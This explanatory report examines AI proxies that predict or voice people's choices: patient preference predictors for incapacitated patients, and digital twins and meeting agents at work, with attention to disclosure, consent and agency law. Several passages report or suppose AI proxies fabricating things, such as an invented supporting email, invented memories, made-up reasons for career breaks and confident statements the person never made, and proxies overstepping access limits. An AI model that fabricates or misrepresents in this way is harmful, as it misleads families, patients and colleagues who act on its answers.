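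Mor Naaman, a researcher on the study of biased assistants, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. A proxy could enforce the same order by asking the lead for an answer and a reason before showing its draft. When this isn't practical, the software should at least mark the entry as one where the lead saw the draft first, and exclude that entry when calculating the proxy's accuracy.

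## Predicting treatment choices for patients who cannot decide

A patient in a coma can't check or overrule an answer given on their behalf. If the answer is wrong and doctors withdraw life support because of it, nobody can undo the mistake. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make key decisions about their treatment when those decisions are due.

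Under the order of priority used in medical ethics, doctors and relatives first look for wishes the patient stated beforehand, ideally in an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want if they lost capacity. If none applies, a surrogate, usually a close relative, uses substituted judgment, which means trying to decide as the patient would have. If nobody knows enough about the patient's values to do that, they choose what seems best for the patient. Many people never write a directive, and many directives are too vague to settle the question, so relatives often have to predict what the patient would have chosen.

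### How well relatives predict

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 studies. Researchers asked people which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked each person's surrogate to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives the review's margin of error as 63% to 72%, and reports that surrogates were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current state of health, but only 58% of the time about scenarios involving dementia, where patients are more likely to need a surrogate.

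Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted treatment choices no more accurately than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy overall. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* compares some of the studies by percentage agreement, which ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. One of those studies did find higher accuracy when surrogates and patients had discussed the patient's preferences.

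A high percentage of correct predictions can mean little when nearly all patients make the same choice. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa measures agreement while allowing for chance, with 0 being the level expected by chance and 1 being perfect agreement. Across the study's four scenarios, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

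The 68% figure may be unfair to surrogates, because patients' own preferences sometimes change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways, so no surrogate could get close to 100%. But surrogates in a real emergency are frightened and grieving, and many aren't trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on their preferences.

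### From similar patients to one patient

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule could predict patients' choices as well as surrogates could. The rule assumed that patients would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were easier than average, and many described the prognosis only in words, so the researchers had to decide which descriptions counted as hopeless. Still, the rule matched the surrogates' accuracy without using any information about the individual patient.

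In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a proposed Patient Preference Predictor (PPP). It would use large surveys to link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion, then estimate what a particular patient would probably want. Critics objected that these correlations are not the patient's reasons. Suppose a woman would refuse a ventilator because of how her father died on one. A predictor that recommends refusal because most women her age refuse would reach the right answer without considering her father's death.

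Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a personalised version, the P4. They begin with the case of S, a 26-year-old in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The P4 would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about S, such as emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of medical appointments. It could also learn from questionnaires, relatives' accounts, or an app that had asked her to choose between, for example, a longer life and less pain. Developers could give health records more weight than shopping history by training the model on them more times.

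The P4 would predict which treatment S would want and how much say she would want her family to have. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how strongly she would feel. It might predict that she would want tube feeding to continue even if most women like her would not.

### What exists so far

Nobody had finished and tested a P4 based on a language model by April 2026, when *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* reported that work on one was under way. The closest system, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), applied other machine-learning methods to data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. Two of its developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the P4. The system's average accuracy reached 70.6%. Surrogates were about as accurate in published studies, but those studies involved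 different people and questions, so the result doesn't show whether the system or a surrogate would better predict the same patient's choices.

Researchers have also tested whether GPT-4 can predict treatment choices from earlier ones. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested it on 50 synthetic cancer patients, giving it 28 of each patient's choices and asking it to predict 20 more. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* used up to five choices about kidney transplants from each of 605 synthetic patients. The researchers generated these patients from real people's answers, but simulated choices follow whatever pattern produced them. So a good score would not show that GPT-4 can predict the choices of a real patient who is frightened or changes their mind.

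*The Enduring Promise* also draws on Park's interview study, arguing that accuracy of around 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is a normalised accuracy, while the surrogates' 68% is simple agreement. The comparable figure from the current version of Park's study is 69.4% with interviews alone. Matching survey answers is harder in one respect, because many questions have more than two options. Still, these figures don't show that a model would predict a patient's choice about life support more accurately than the patient's husband or wife.

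It is nearly impossible to test a predictor on the patients it is meant for, because they can't say what they want, may die, or may see things differently if they recover. *The Enduring Promise* therefore proposes asking healthy people about hypothetical situations and comparing their answers with predictions by surrogates and by the model. Researchers could also question people who are likely to lose capacity soon, and ask them again if they recover. Any such test should include a simple rule like the one from 2007, to show whether personalising the model makes its predictions more accurate.

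### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that even a working P4 would have little value. A P4 is supposed to be accurate and to base its answer on the patient's own values. If the record contains clear evidence of those values, the family and doctors can read it themselves and don't need the model. If the record lacks such evidence, the model fills the gap with general patterns from its training, so it does much the same thing as the population-based predictor, even though its answer looks personal.

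Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. The alternative to a P4 is a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search Alice's messages and posts and quote passages for and against treatment, each with its date and source. Both tools are only proposals so far.

| Alice's record | P4 | Retriever |
|---|---|---|
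| A recent message to a close friend saying she can imagine nothing worse than such a life | Predicts that she would refuse life support, without the context | Shows the message and when and to whom she sent it |
| Nothing relevant | Answers anyway | Finds nothing, or shows unrelated passages |
| Years of religious statements against withdrawing life support, and recent private doubts | Probably repeats the more frequent view | Shows both |

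The third case is the most realistic. Alice kept expressing her old view to her family because she feared their judgment, so how often she stated a view is a poor guide to what she believed. Weighting recent or private messages more heavily wouldn't help, because both views appear in recent private messages. But Marchegiani's prediction about the P4 assumes plain fine-tuning on text without dates or recipients. A model given the dated messages in its context might detect the change, although it would still have to infer whether Alice was being honest with her friend or her family.

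*The Enduring Promise* appeared a month before Marchegiani's paper and answers similar criticisms. It treats the fallback on general patterns as a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. It also suggests that a P4 could give reasons that people can check, such as a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. But a fine-tuned model might invent that email, just as the journalist's agent invented a fall at a party. Checking whether the email exists requires searching the record, so this defence works only if the P4 includes something like Marchegiani's retriever.

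### Evidence that nobody can simply read

The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is scattered. Suppose Alice never wrote about life support. She turned down back surgery because it might have weakened her legs, and she gave up a well-paid job to spend more time climbing. But she also wrote that her grandmother, paralysed by a stroke, still enjoyed every visit. These facts are relevant to whether Alice would accept paralysis, but none is decisive. A search for statements about life support might miss all three, and even if it found them, somebody would have to decide what they imply together.

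In Park's study, the interviews contained direct answers to some survey questions but gave some basis for inferring the answers to far more, which suggests that cases requiring inference are common. Marchegiani's argument has little bearing on these cases, where a model might add something. But inference is unreliable, and even the simulations with full records were often wrong when they differed from the generic answer.

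Prediction has a clearer advantage when the record consists of choices between treatments. Suppose a patient prefers 12 months in good health to 18 months confined to bed, but would choose 30 months in bed over the same 12 healthy months. The extra time becomes worth the loss of health somewhere between 18 and 30 months, so this patient would probably also choose 36 months in bed, although they never said so. Anyone can work that out from two choices, but predicting from 28 choices that also vary the cost and the chance of long-term survival takes a statistical model. The prediction would still come from the patient's own choices, as Marchegiani requires, and if the model were simple, people could see how much weight it gave to each factor.

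The retriever also makes inferences. Marchegiani's example output lists "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence for continuing treatment and registering as an organ donor as evidence against it. Neither conclusion follows, because many religious people accept the withdrawal of life support, and organ donation usually concerns what happens after death. The family can at least see the quotations and reject the labels, which they can't do with a single prediction from a fine-tuned model.

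Marchegiani relies on families and doctors to interpret the quotations well. The surrogate studies give some reason to doubt that they will, because hearing the patient's views beforehand didn't reliably make surrogates more accurate. Researchers could test this by giving some surrogates the quotations, some a prediction, some both and some neither, then comparing the surrogates' answers with those the patients had given privately.

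The retriever is also a greater threat to privacy. Its quotations might reveal to relatives an affair, the patient's sexual orientation, or what other people wrote in the same conversations. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial reviewer bound by confidentiality could see the results first.

### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Annoni, another critic of the P4, argues that autonomy depends on how a decision is made as well as on its outcome. Marchegiani explains this view as requiring that the preference come from the patient through some act of self-determination. Funer and Hempeler make a similar point about advance directives, which they regard as decisions, not just evidence of what someone would decide. For example, someone who would certainly agree to donate a kidney if asked has not yet agreed to donate one.

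Earp and colleagues accept that autonomy involves more than getting what one would have chosen, but argue that respect for it comes in degrees. If there is no directive, using a prediction based on the patient's own values may respect autonomy more than ignoring those values. A relative's guess isn't an act of the patient either, so Annoni's objection also applies to ordinary substituted judgment. This is a good defence of using predictions when a patient left no instructions, but it gives no reason to let a prediction override a directive.

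A competent person could turn a prediction into a decision by approving it. *The Enduring Promise* discusses a suggestion to have a P4 draft a directive for the person to edit while they still have capacity. The draft might influence their answer, as proxies' drafts can, but they could notice errors that nobody could correct later. Some critics would rather spend the money on encouraging people to write directives themselves. Supporters of the P4 reply that decades of such efforts have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influenced treatment decisions at the end of life.

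There is also disagreement about what the P4 should predict. Suppose a patient was so afraid of needles that they would have refused an intravenous drug, although they wanted to live. *The Enduring Promise* says that the P4 should recommend the drug, because it should follow the person's deeper values rather than every choice they would actually make. But the proposed tests compare predictions with people's stated choices, so this recommendation would count as an error. Someone would also have to decide which refusals express a person's values and which express only fear, and this could let developers or doctors overrule choices they consider unwise.

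### When the patient has changed

A model trained on old messages may accurately predict what the patient wanted two years ago but not what they would want now. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal of a heart transplant attracted media attention in 2008. She later changed her mind, had the operation, and said at 18 that she was glad. A model based on her earlier statements would probably have predicted that she would still refuse.

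The paper discusses a possible solution called a digital life model, which would simulate how someone's values might change in different circumstances. It would combine information about the person with evidence of how similar people expected to react to an illness and how they actually reacted. This could correct a common error in how people predict their own reactions, but it would also rely again on the population data that the P4 was meant to move beyond.

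Better prediction can't settle every case. Suppose a retired professor once wrote that life with dementia would not be worth living, and now has dementia but seems to enjoy music and company. The P4 might correctly predict that the professor, if briefly restored to full capacity, would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia. That would leave open the ethical question of whether the earlier view should govern the treatment of someone who now seems content. *The Enduring Promise* recommends finding out what incapacitated patients want now, as far as they can express it, because their present wishes may offer a clue to their earlier values and may also matter in themselves. A predictor that used only the old record would leave out these present wishes.

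### Relief or extra pressure for families

Supporters hope a prediction would make relatives feel less alone with the decision. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) report that 78.9% of 1,169 people surveyed would want a predictor involved if a car accident left them unable to decide. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else liked the idea. But they wanted surrogates to control how decisions were made, and some worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. The five who would not use a predictor said they had decided according to the patient's best interests.

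A prediction could also make the decision harder. A daughter who thinks her mother would want treatment may feel that she has to prove it when the software predicts otherwise, and a percentage can look more authoritative than her memories. *The Enduring Promise* replies that doctors already expect families to explain their views, that families could decline to use the P4, and that a disagreement might help a relative notice that they were following their own wishes rather than the patient's. But a family can't easily ignore an unwelcome prediction after seeing it, so they would have to decline the P4 beforehand.

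### A prototype for planning ahead

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) tested how people would respond to an AI proxy for these decisions. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 40 or over tried ACPAgent, a proxy built on GPT-4o. They chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and decided whether they would want CPR if their heart stopped.

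Participants saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after making each choice. They then said whether they agreed and could give feedback or change their preferences. The software simulated training by putting their latest answers in the prompt for the next scenario, without changing the model's weights.

The agent's recommendations matched only 56 of the 75 choices that participants made before seeing them. After seeing the recommendations, participants agreed with 65 of the 75 (86.7%), including nine that were the opposite of what they had just chosen. Readers can also calculate a simple baseline from the study's table of individual decisions.

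| Measure | Cases out of 75 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed after reading the recommendation | 65 | 86.7% |
| Recommendation matched the participant's earlier choice | 56 | 74.7% |
| Commonest choice in each scenario matched the participant's | 53 | 70.7% |

The baseline relies on hindsight, because it uses the participants' own choices to find the most common one. Another baseline avoids this by assuming that each person will repeat their choice from the previous scenario. It would have been right for 43 of the last 60 choices, and the agent was right for 44. These figures provide little evidence that the agent was better than a simple rule, but with so few people they can't show that it wasn't.

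Agreement after seeing the agent's recommendation is also the wrong measure for a proxy that will answer when the person it represents can't. The participants had just read an argument for the recommendation, written in terms of their own stated values. In the nine reversals, that argument may have helped them notice something they had overlooked, or it may simply have persuaded them. An unconscious patient can't reconsider, so a proxy has to predict the answer without the patient's help. Even the 56 matches are only modest evidence that the agent can do this, because the participants had stated their preferences minutes earlier and had been giving the agent feedback on very similar questions.

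Participants wanted much more control over what the agent considered and how it answered. Several wanted details of the illness, the likely suffering and the cost, and one suggested setting a spending limit, such as $500,000, to avoid burdening her children. Others disliked having to answer yes or no and wanted to attach conditions or see a percentage. Participants also wanted to know who owned the system and who could read their data. One woman said her confidence would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested the agent. Another liked the idea of an agent that changed with her as she aged, but worried about letting it keep learning.

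One mother doubted that CPR would work but chose it in most scenarios because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. A prediction based only on her views on pain and survival would probably be wrong about her choices.

### Deciding, advising or presenting evidence

The participants disagreed about how much authority an agent should have. One said that a bot could not make such a painful decision. Another would trust it more than a doctor, because she expected a doctor to attempt CPR regardless. Several wanted a human witness or a final human decision. Sim and colleagues favour a role between tool and decision-maker, in which the agent argues for the patient's recorded wishes.

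Rid and Wendler had already described three roles for the population-based predictor. It could inform the discussion, set a default that the surrogate may reject, or set a stronger default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Another proposal would give an algorithm the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate. *The Enduring Promise* recommends that any first use of a P4 be advisory, with people remaining responsible for the decision.

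Current evidence doesn't justify giving these predictions a larger role. A sensible procedure would be to show the family relevant passages from the patient's record and ask for their own judgment before revealing any prediction. The software should also show what the model predicts without the record, so the family can recognise a generic answer.

Without a prediction, a doctor who has never spoken to the patient may have to choose treatment for someone with no close relatives. Six of Sim and colleagues' 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to act for them. A prediction could add more in such cases than for a patient with a devoted family, but nobody would know the isolated patient well enough to notice if it was wrong. A hospital could appoint an independent advocate to read the record and challenge the prediction before doctors act on it.

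## Proxies in meetings and workplaces: disclosure and consent

Unlike an unconscious patient, an absent colleague can usually correct a proxy within days. But the people who consult a proxy at work may not know whether an answer comes from the colleague or from software, and the software may have learned from messages those people wrote.

### Executives, employees and job candidates

Jeremy Allaire, who runs the digital currency company Circle, used Claude to build an agent from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), the agent began as a writing assistant. Allaire then opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can consult it about an idea before taking the idea to him. The article doesn't mention the agent having power to approve anything. The only evidence that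 the agent thinks like Allaire is that it impressed him. He says it is available to anyone "who wants to have a dialogue with me", which could lead employees to treat its answers as his.

Microsoft's *Meet DigitalMe* (2026) describes an agent that replies for employees in Teams and Outlook, the company's chat and email programs, using documents and channels its user can open. It can also create tasks. At present, the agent mostly passes on what the user could have looked up, but Microsoft plans to add memory and information about how each user works. The company reports that the agent handled 158 questions in a one-hour session and that it answers about 90% of questions satisfactorily. At that rate, about 16 of the 158 answers would have been unsatisfactory, and even a satisfactory answer isn't necessarily what the presenter would have said.

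Stoller (2026), in *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin to the first interview*, reports that Ashutosh Garg, who heads the recruitment-software company Eightfold AI, has launched TwinCafe, a platform where job seekers upload a résumé, a LinkedIn profile and work samples, and get a link to a digital twin that recruiters can question. Garg predicts that recruiters will talk to the twin before they meet the candidate, and may eventually send their own agents to do it. Stoller doesn't report any interview that a twin has given.

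Garg expects the twin to take over the part of a first interview in which recruiters check facts. But a twin built from a résumé can't verify it, and would repeat any false claim in it. Garg also wants twins to explain career breaks. If the documents give no reason for a break, the model may invent one, and the candidate might never learn why the recruiter lost interest.

Whether people accept a substitute seems to depend on what they expected. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his AI double. "They actually want to meet me," he told The Straits Times. By contrast, the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky says his chatbot has about 100 conversations a day, though he advises the company whose software he used to make it. Many people who write to Rachitsky are strangers who might otherwise get no reply, while Shipley's students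 could reasonably expect some of his time.

### Stand-ins that people operated by hand

Much of the research on meeting proxies goes back to Leong, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Dittos*. A Ditto is an agent that looks and sounds like an absent person and has some of their knowledge. After discussing the idea with six focus groups, the researchers had 39 people at a large technology company hold meetings with two agents, a Ditto and a "Delegate" that didn't resemble the absent colleague. The Ditto showed more promise for creating a sense of presence, building trust and informing decisions. But a hidden person operated the agents, a method called Wizard of Oz, so the study shows how colleagues respond to a competent lookalike without establishing whether software can be that competent.

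*I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* also used a hidden operator. Fifteen pairs of people who knew each other met in virtual reality to plan a weekend with Lee, a fictional friend who had sent a stand-in. The stand-in gave recorded answers about the place, activity and food, and promised to answer other questions later. Fourteen pairs considered Lee's preferences, and one participant switched from pizza to beef noodles after the stand-in pointed at a bowl of them. This is weak evidence that stand-ins give absent people more influence, because the instructions told everyone to consider all three people's preferences and no pair planned a weekend without the stand-in for comparison.

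The researchers then asked 15 other people to watch recordings of two of these meetings from the stand-in's position, as if they were the absent friend. Most viewers recorded comments as they watched, but their comments could not change the discussion. One viewer objected to swimming and then heard the pair choose a beach. A real team can reopen a decision, but only if the absent person sends a correction before the others book the trip or write the code.

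### When a proxy should speak up

The stand-in mostly waited for questions. A proxy that takes a fuller part in a meeting has to detect when the absent person would have spoken. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for this purpose, called CAPA, and tests it on recordings of 137 meetings in which four people played a team designing a remote control. CAPA took the place of one of them. It built a profile of that person from the first 60% of the meeting and was tested on the rest.

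CAPA keeps a running summary of the topic, decisions, open questions, each person's position, the points already made and whose turn it is to speak. It uses this summary to decide whether to speak and which point to make, and a separate model call puts the point into words. After each turn, CAPA compares what happened with what it had predicted and corrects the summary. Khan and colleagues compared CAPA with a model that had the same background information and a longer stretch of transcript, but no summary.

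Both systems were scored on 1,126 ideas that the replaced participants had put forward. For each idea, the system was given the conversation until shortly before the person spoke, and had about five turns to make the same point. In one meeting, someone asked whether there were lights beneath the buttons. The simpler model stayed silent, while CAPA suggested putting the lights around or inside the buttons, which is what the real participant said next.

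| Outcome | Transcript only | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed silent | 51.4% | 2.5% |
| Made the person's point in time (credited recovery) | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke without earning credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Credited share of the times it spoke | 54% | 54% |

The last row, which follows from the others, makes the result look less impressive. CAPA made the right point twice as often because it spoke twice as often. When it spoke, it was no more likely than the simpler model to make the person's point. Matching the simpler model's rate is still an achievement if that model spoke only at the easiest moments, but nearly half of CAPA's contributions earned no credit.

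Not all of those were mistakes. Some were late or incomplete, and others were different points that the person's briefing supported. Nobody asked the participants whether they would have wanted the software to make those points for them. Only 0.6% of CAPA's output had no basis in its background information or the discussion. But a proxy can misrepresent someone without inventing anything, for example by pressing a point that the person had decided to drop.

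The silence rate also favors talkative proxies, because every test uses a moment when the person had something to say. A proxy that spoke at every opportunity would score a perfect 0%. Neither this rate nor credited recovery measures how often CAPA would interrupt when the person would have listened. And because the meetings were recordings, the other participants couldn't react to CAPA. A live team might ignore a misplaced remark, or might take it as their colleague's opinion and change the design.

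The role-play may matter less than these other limits. On ten recordings of real research meetings, CAPA recovered 73.6% of the ideas and was silent on 1.2%, though there were only 47 ideas to recover. Language models did most of the scoring and agreed reasonably well with human judges on a sample (kappa of 0.71).

### What a label tells the recipient

A recipient can know that an agent is artificial and still not know whose words it is speaking. In *IRL Dittos* (Lee, Junuzovic and colleagues, 2025), researchers projected a life-sized AI likeness of an intern, called a Ditto, into an office corridor for part of each day over four days. It had the intern's face and a clone of the intern's voice, but its video and slow replies helped reveal that it was artificial. One colleague didn't know whether to treat it as the intern or as an AI agent. Another found it rude and asked whether to blame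 the software or the intern.

In *The Wade Test*, an AI label lowered people's ratings of executives' answers even when the label was false. A proxy's likeness to the person it represents has the opposite effect. A later paper also titled *Dittos*, by several of the same researchers (Cutrell, Tang and colleagues, 2026), reports that colleagues may trust a Ditto more than a generic assistant even when the same AI system generates both. Neither effect depends on whether the answer is right. A more useful experiment would give people faithful and unfaithful answers from a proxy, with and without a label, and measure whether the label helps them reject the unfaithful ones.

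Cutrell and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone can solve the problem. They argue that if a Ditto works because people forget what it is, a mandatory label defeats its purpose, though they say they aren't calling for deception. Their argument has some force for small talk in a corridor, where a feeling of company may be the whole point. It is much weaker when a colleague is about to act on an answer, since a label doesn't make the information less useful. Over three years, they also saw Dittos invent memories and confidently say things the person never would, which is a good reason to keep the label. DigitalMe puts a notice at the start of every message, which seems a minor inconvenience in a work chat, and some laws may require one anyway.

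Colleagues who are told that an answer comes from AI still don't know how the AI arrived at it. Andersson and Elmqvist point out that a colleague who doubts a proxy's answer can't tell whether the proxy has an incomplete picture of the person, the model has made something up, or the colleague didn't know the person's view. They conclude that colleagues can't learn when such a proxy fails, because colleagues have no independent access to what the person thinks. That conclusion is too pessimistic for most workplaces, where colleagues can ask the person later. But checking takes effort, and it may be awkward to tell a manager that you didn't believe their proxy.

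Their proposed remedy is more convincing. They would label the person's own statements separately from the software's inferences and link to the source where there is one. The SEAM researchers, who ran the virtual-reality study, similarly suggest a symbol for answers that the absent person has verified.

### Decision, forecast or draft

Suppose a human colleague asks the engineering lead's proxy in a meeting whether the team may use a new library. If the proxy just answers "No", the colleague can't tell which of these it means:

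| Fuller reply | Status | What the colleague can do |
|---|---|---|
| "The lead ruled this library out on Monday." | Decision | Check the source and comply |
| "The lead would probably refuse." | Forecast | Plan for a refusal, but ask before doing anything costly |
| "I have drafted a refusal for the lead to approve." | Draft | Wait for the lead |

A confidence score would help only with the forecast. For a decision, the colleague needs to know that the lead made it, and for a draft, whether the lead has approved it.

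*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote stories about AI clones of managers. One manager wanted to define in advance which decisions her clone could settle and which it had to pass to her. Another proposed giving agents a visible rank, with staff acting on an agent's instructions only once it had reached "Gold". A third worried that meetings would be wasted if a manager returned and reversed what the clone had said. These situations are imagined, so they show what people worry about but don't measure how often such problems occur.

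*Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) describes SecondVoice, a system that voices a point only after a person approves it. People in the same room each wear a headset and can privately choose a point they hesitate to raise. Once they confirm it, a virtual character visible to everyone says it without naming them. The group knows that somebody present approved the point, but not who. When a Ditto speaks, the group knows whom it represents but cannot tell whether that person approved what it said.

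Half of the 16 participants used SecondVoice to express something they hadn't said aloud, while about a fifth used an anonymous text board that way. Some still worried about timing and about how the system reworded their points. An absent person can't confirm each point during the meeting, but could approve a few beforehand and have the proxy defer on everything else.

### Reaching the person behind the proxy

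A recipient who wants a real decision needs a way to reach the principal, and the principal needs to know what the proxy has said. One colleague in the corridor study arranged with the Ditto to meet the intern at a café, which could only work if the intern heard about the plan. Cutrell and colleagues include reporting back in their definition of a Ditto. In their trial with student interns, Dittos represented two senior mentors. The mentors often picked up the same topics when they later met the interns in person. One noticed that several interns had asked similar questions and gave his Ditto a long list of answers.

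Interrupting the principal during the conversation may not work as well. In Cheng (2025), 18 pairs of people talked on a voice call. One person in each pair did arithmetic during the call while an agent helped with their replies. People could do both tasks well when the agent handled the replies by itself, but not when they shared control with it. A busy principal may therefore do better with one clear question after the meeting than with many small ones during it.

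Perhaps some conversations should not go to a proxy. In workshops run by Hu and colleagues, participants wanted workers to have a protected right to ask for a human. One wanted a person to review any decision about hiring, firing or promotion. Another said a one-on-one meeting was a chance to make a good impression, which is hard to do when the manager isn't there.

### Consent to being modelled

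At a gaming-media company in Shandong, China, a former employee's avatar still answers colleagues' questions. It introduces itself as the digital avatar of an ex-employee, organises spreadsheets, prepares presentations and sends calendar invitations. An anonymous source at the company told People's Daily (*Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo*, 2026) that the employee had agreed to the avatar, and that it was less clever than the employee.

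Consent that a person gives when leaving a job may not cover every later use of their avatar. Someone who agrees to let it explain old spreadsheets may not expect it to advise on new projects under their name for years. They can no longer see its answers, and they have little reason to keep its record up to date. An agreement should therefore state which tasks the avatar may do, when the company must delete it, and whether the company will pay for its use.

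Some proxies can be built without the person's help. An open-source tool called colleague.skill, released in March 2026, builds an agent from a worker's chat logs, weekly reports and other documents. Its creator, Zhou Tianyi of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wants to preserve knowledge that disappears when people leave. Anyone who has the files can upload them without the worker's knowledge. According to People's Daily, some companies also require current staff to hand over their expertise in this form as a normal part of the job.

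Deng Xiaoxian, who manages AI products, objects that such a tool could take someone's job and then keep them working for the company forever without pay. Deng responded with an "anti-distillation" tool. A worker puts in the file the company asked for and gets back a version that looks complete but leaves out the valuable parts. When China Daily tried it on an editorial guide, the tool turned specific advice to open a feature with a character in a scene into a remark that openings can take different forms.

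This form of resistance makes sense when people could lose their jobs for refusing openly. Both managers and workers in Hu and colleagues' workshops expected employers to replace people who refused, although one participant thought that workers with scarce skills could refuse successfully. A company that forces people to cooperate may end up with a proxy that gives bland, generic answers and not know why, so a company that wants an accurate proxy has a practical reason to make refusal safe.

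### Colleagues whose messages are in the record

The principal's consent doesn't cover everyone whose words the proxy uses. Allaire's internal communications presumably include messages that other people wrote, and a chat log uploaded to colleague.skill always includes someone else's messages. In the corridor study, the Ditto mentioned one colleague's interest in ships, which the intern had learned about indirectly. That colleague was surprised, despite having signed a consent form for the study.

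In the same study, signs warned passers-by that entering the marked area meant agreeing to be recorded, and they could avoid the cameras by taking another route. Employees can't avoid their company's chat system that way. Asking for consent from everyone who ever wrote to the principal would be fair but hardly practical. A builder could keep only the principal's own messages, but many of them, such as "Yes, but only this one", are of no use to a proxy without the messages they answer.

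A workable compromise would be to keep questions asked in shared project channels, remove remarks about people's private lives, and ask before using direct messages. The software should also check what the recipient is allowed to see. Otherwise, a proxy with all of its principal's access may answer a junior colleague from a file that only managers should read.

### Conditions for an acceptable duplicate

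Philosophers call a partial digital copy of a real person a digital duplicate. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), propose a minimal principle under which creating and using one is permissible if five conditions hold:

- There is informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
- It has at least some positive value.
- People who interact with it know what it is.
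- Somebody has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm.
- Nothing suggests that the situation calls for the real person's presence.

The last condition is the hardest to apply at work, because people disagree about which situations it covers. In Hu and colleagues' workshops, a company vice-president called induction sessions for new staff repetitive and entirely replaceable. A worker with a year or two of experience said these sessions were exactly when a newcomer needs a real person. The right to ask for a human would let the recipient decide. That would work for an induction session, but a job applicant might hesitate to turn down a recruiter's agent for fear of seeming difficult.

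Another objection is that the second condition asks for too little. A clone that saves a manager an hour a day has some value, even if the staff who have to talk to it feel ignored. One worker told Hu and colleagues that there would be no reason to respect a manager who wouldn't make the effort to work with staff in person. Defenders of the principle can reply that it sets a minimum, and that the harm to staff counts under the fourth condition. They can say the same about colleagues whose messages are in the record, since the first condition most naturally refers to the person being copied. But if the company treats those colleagues' interests as a risk to reduce, it can weigh them without asking the colleagues.

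The Shandong avatar does fairly well by these standards. It announces what it is and does routine work, and the former employee reportedly agreed to it. The weak point is consent to its continuing use, which would require that the former employee can find out what the avatar now does and have the company switch it off.

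## Who is bound by a proxy's answers and who is liable

An employee who agrees to have a proxy hasn't agreed to every promise the proxy might make. If the engineering lead's proxy correctly predicts that the lead would sign a contract, the lead still hasn't signed it. Whether the proxy's "yes" counts as the lead's depends on what the lead and the company have authorised and what they have led other people to believe.

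### Authority to act for someone else

Agency law covers people who act for someone else, called the principal. Estate agents and purchasing managers are examples. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes American agency law, and courts often follow it. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to do it.

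Predicting the principal's wishes matters only within a task the principal has assigned. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although other services cost $75 and $100. The boss set an urgent goal and left the method open, so the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx. Correctly guessing that the boss would love a new car would not give the assistant authority to buy one.

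Authority can lapse without anyone withdrawing it. A human agent loses it when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. A proxy with an outdated record can also give answers its principal would no longer agree to, but it may have no way of detecting this.

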